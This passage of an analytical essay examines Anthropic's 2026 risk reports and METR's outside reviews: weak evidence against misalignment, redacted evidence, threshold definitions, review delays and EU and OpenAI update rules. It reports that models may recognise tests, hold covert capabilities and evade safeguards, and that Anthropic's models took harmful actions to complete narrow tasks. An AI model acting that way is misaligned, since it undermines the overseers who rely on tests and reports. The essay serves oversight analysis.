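The safeguards earned less credit partly because the internal report included examples, missing from the public version, that led the reviewers to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Evidence on alignment training may also be weaker than it looks, because models can sometimes recognise when they are being tested.

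METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". METR could still agree that the risk was low, because a weak argument can have a correct conclusion. The reviewers were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. If the methods would have missed it, a finding of low risk is very weak evidence. Suppose a method rates the risk "low" 95% of the time when it is low, and 80% of the time when it is high. A reader who was 90% sure that the risk was low should be only about 91% sure after seeing a "low" rating.

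Anthropic had conceded part of this in advance. It listed among the report's limitations that its models might have stronger covert capabilities or recognise tests more often than it believed, and that capabilities or tendencies might change suddenly with scale. Seven weeks before the review, Anthropic also accepted in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the summer's incidents reflected two alignment problems as well as poor security. The models had engaged in motivated reasoning and had been willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. These admissions make the report more honest but do not supply the missing evidence.

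### Closer access and its limits

Anthropic has since given METR more access. Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese news outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that six METR staff had received company hardware, desks, and almost the same access to internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto their published risk analysis, though it can redact confidential information.

The first results came out on 5 November. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that these models had already crossed the early warning threshold for automated research. Anthropic had decided, with less confidence than before, that they had not. Its best tests were no longer informative because the models did so well on them.

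This disagreement matters because Anthropic must obtain an outside review if a report is significantly redacted and covers a model that Anthropic itself believes has crossed the threshold. Otherwise, it needs one only if the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body separate from its board, asks for it. Anthropic also revised the definition of the threshold on 8 July, a week before the coverage date. Under the new wording, AI that greatly speeds up research does not cross the threshold if overall progress stays constant or slows. Anthropic wants to detect progress that feeds on itself, and says this idea has been difficult to define. But because Anthropic both decides whether a model has crossed the threshold and can change the definition, it should expect outsiders to ask for the evidence.

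Outsiders cannot see most of that evidence. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR could share its main conclusions freely. The October review drew on less evidence but had no redactions. Closer access therefore gave METR a better view but left the public more dependent on METR's word. Cotra (2026) worries in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that plans for outside auditing are premature, because companies don't yet make structured claims about risk that an auditor could check.

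Some critics doubt that METR is independent enough to review Anthropic's risk reports. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it is not a meaningful check, citing METR's own statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. He also argues that METR has too few people and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke.

METR's record is some evidence against the charge of bias. In May, METR (2026) wrote that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and the October review was at least as critical. The point about authority is harder to answer, because under the banking regulators' idea of effective challenge, reviewers needed influence as well as competence. METR can publish criticism but cannot hold back a model's release.

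### When safety depends on what a model cannot do

Limited capability is a respectable reason for calling a system safe, but the developer is working to remove it. A simple calculation with invented figures shows the effect. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a model has a dangerous hidden tendency, a 1% chance that it is capable of acting on it with catastrophic results, and a 50% chance that the safeguards fail to stop it:

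0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or 1 in 2,000

The next model is much better at long tasks, and the chance that it is capable enough rises to 20%:

0.10 × 0.20 × 0.50 = 0.01, or 1 in 100

The risk has risen twentyfold, although the model's tendencies and the safeguards have not changed. To bring it back to 1 in 2,000 through safeguards alone, the company would have to reduce the safeguards' chance of failure from 50% to 2.5%. The true increase could be larger, because a more capable model may also be better at evading safeguards. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that the most advanced models are becoming harder to oversee.

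A conclusion based on limited capability therefore holds only until a significantly more capable model is in use. Two measurements from 2026 suggest that development is very fast. In *TasteVal* (October 2026), Jaffe and Sherburn measured how well Claude models chose experiments in AI research. Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient with computing power as the best of the human experts' attempts, and the models' efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), METR calculated from OpenAI's data that the company's base models had reduced their error in predicting unseen text about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025.

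Anthropic's next report is due by the middle of February 2027, so its evidence from 15 July may have to last seven months. If efficiency kept doubling every three months, it would grow fivefold in that time. The risk would not necessarily grow fivefold, since choosing experiments well is a different skill from covert sabotage. But automated research does require choosing experiments well, and Anthropic was already unsure about the automated research threshold in July.

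Outside review adds a further delay. METR (2026) took about a month to review a report on the sabotage risk from a single model, Claude Opus 4.6. Its reviews of the company-wide reports have taken longer:

| Subject of METR's review | Anthropic's report | METR's review | Days between |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 February 2026 | 12 March | 29 |
| Automated research, first risk report | 24 February | 8 May | 73 |
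| Misalignment, second risk report | 14 August | 20 October | 67 |
| Automated research, second risk report | 14 August | 5 November | 83 |

When the October review appeared, the evidence in the report was 97 days old, and Anthropic had released Claude Opus 5 since the coverage date. METR's agreement that the risk was low applied to the July models and did not cover Opus 5.

Publishing a full report every month would probably repeat the mistake that Anthropic says it made with its three-month tests. It might be better to combine a short check after every notable gain in capability with a full report at longer intervals. The short check would test whether claims that depend on what models cannot do, such as Claim 1, still hold. Even this arrangement has limits. Cotra, who works at METR but was giving her own views, thinks it is hard to put a confident upper limit on the risk even for a period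 of months.

### Update duties in the EU and at OpenAI

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) comes closer to this arrangement. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act, and Anthropic has signed it. Developers of the most powerful models send the EU's AI Office a risk report on each one. They must update the report when they have reasonable grounds to believe that their case for accepting the risk no longer holds. The code's examples of such grounds include material changes in a model's capabilities, tools or use, serious incidents, and better evaluation methods. If a deliberate change to the model makes the update necessary, the developer must finish the update before releasing the change. Developers must also update the reports on their most capable models on the market at least every six months, with exceptions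 such as for models that have not changed.

These triggers are broader than Anthropic's, and break-ins like those of the summer could activate one. The code is weaker on internal use, because a developer's duty to submit a report begins when it puts a model on the EU market. A company could use an unreleased model such as Model 2 internally for months before then.

OpenAI ties its strictest requirements to capability levels. Under its Preparedness Framework, a model that reaches the "critical" level needs safeguards while it is still in development. On 7 August 2026 the company said it had paused parts of its work on a model called Astra after internal tests showed significant progress in coding and cybersecurity, according to X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026). The report's headline said the model had crossed the critical level. Unlike a fixed schedule, a capability threshold can keep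 pace with development, provided the company tests often enough during training and its tests can still distinguish one level from the next.
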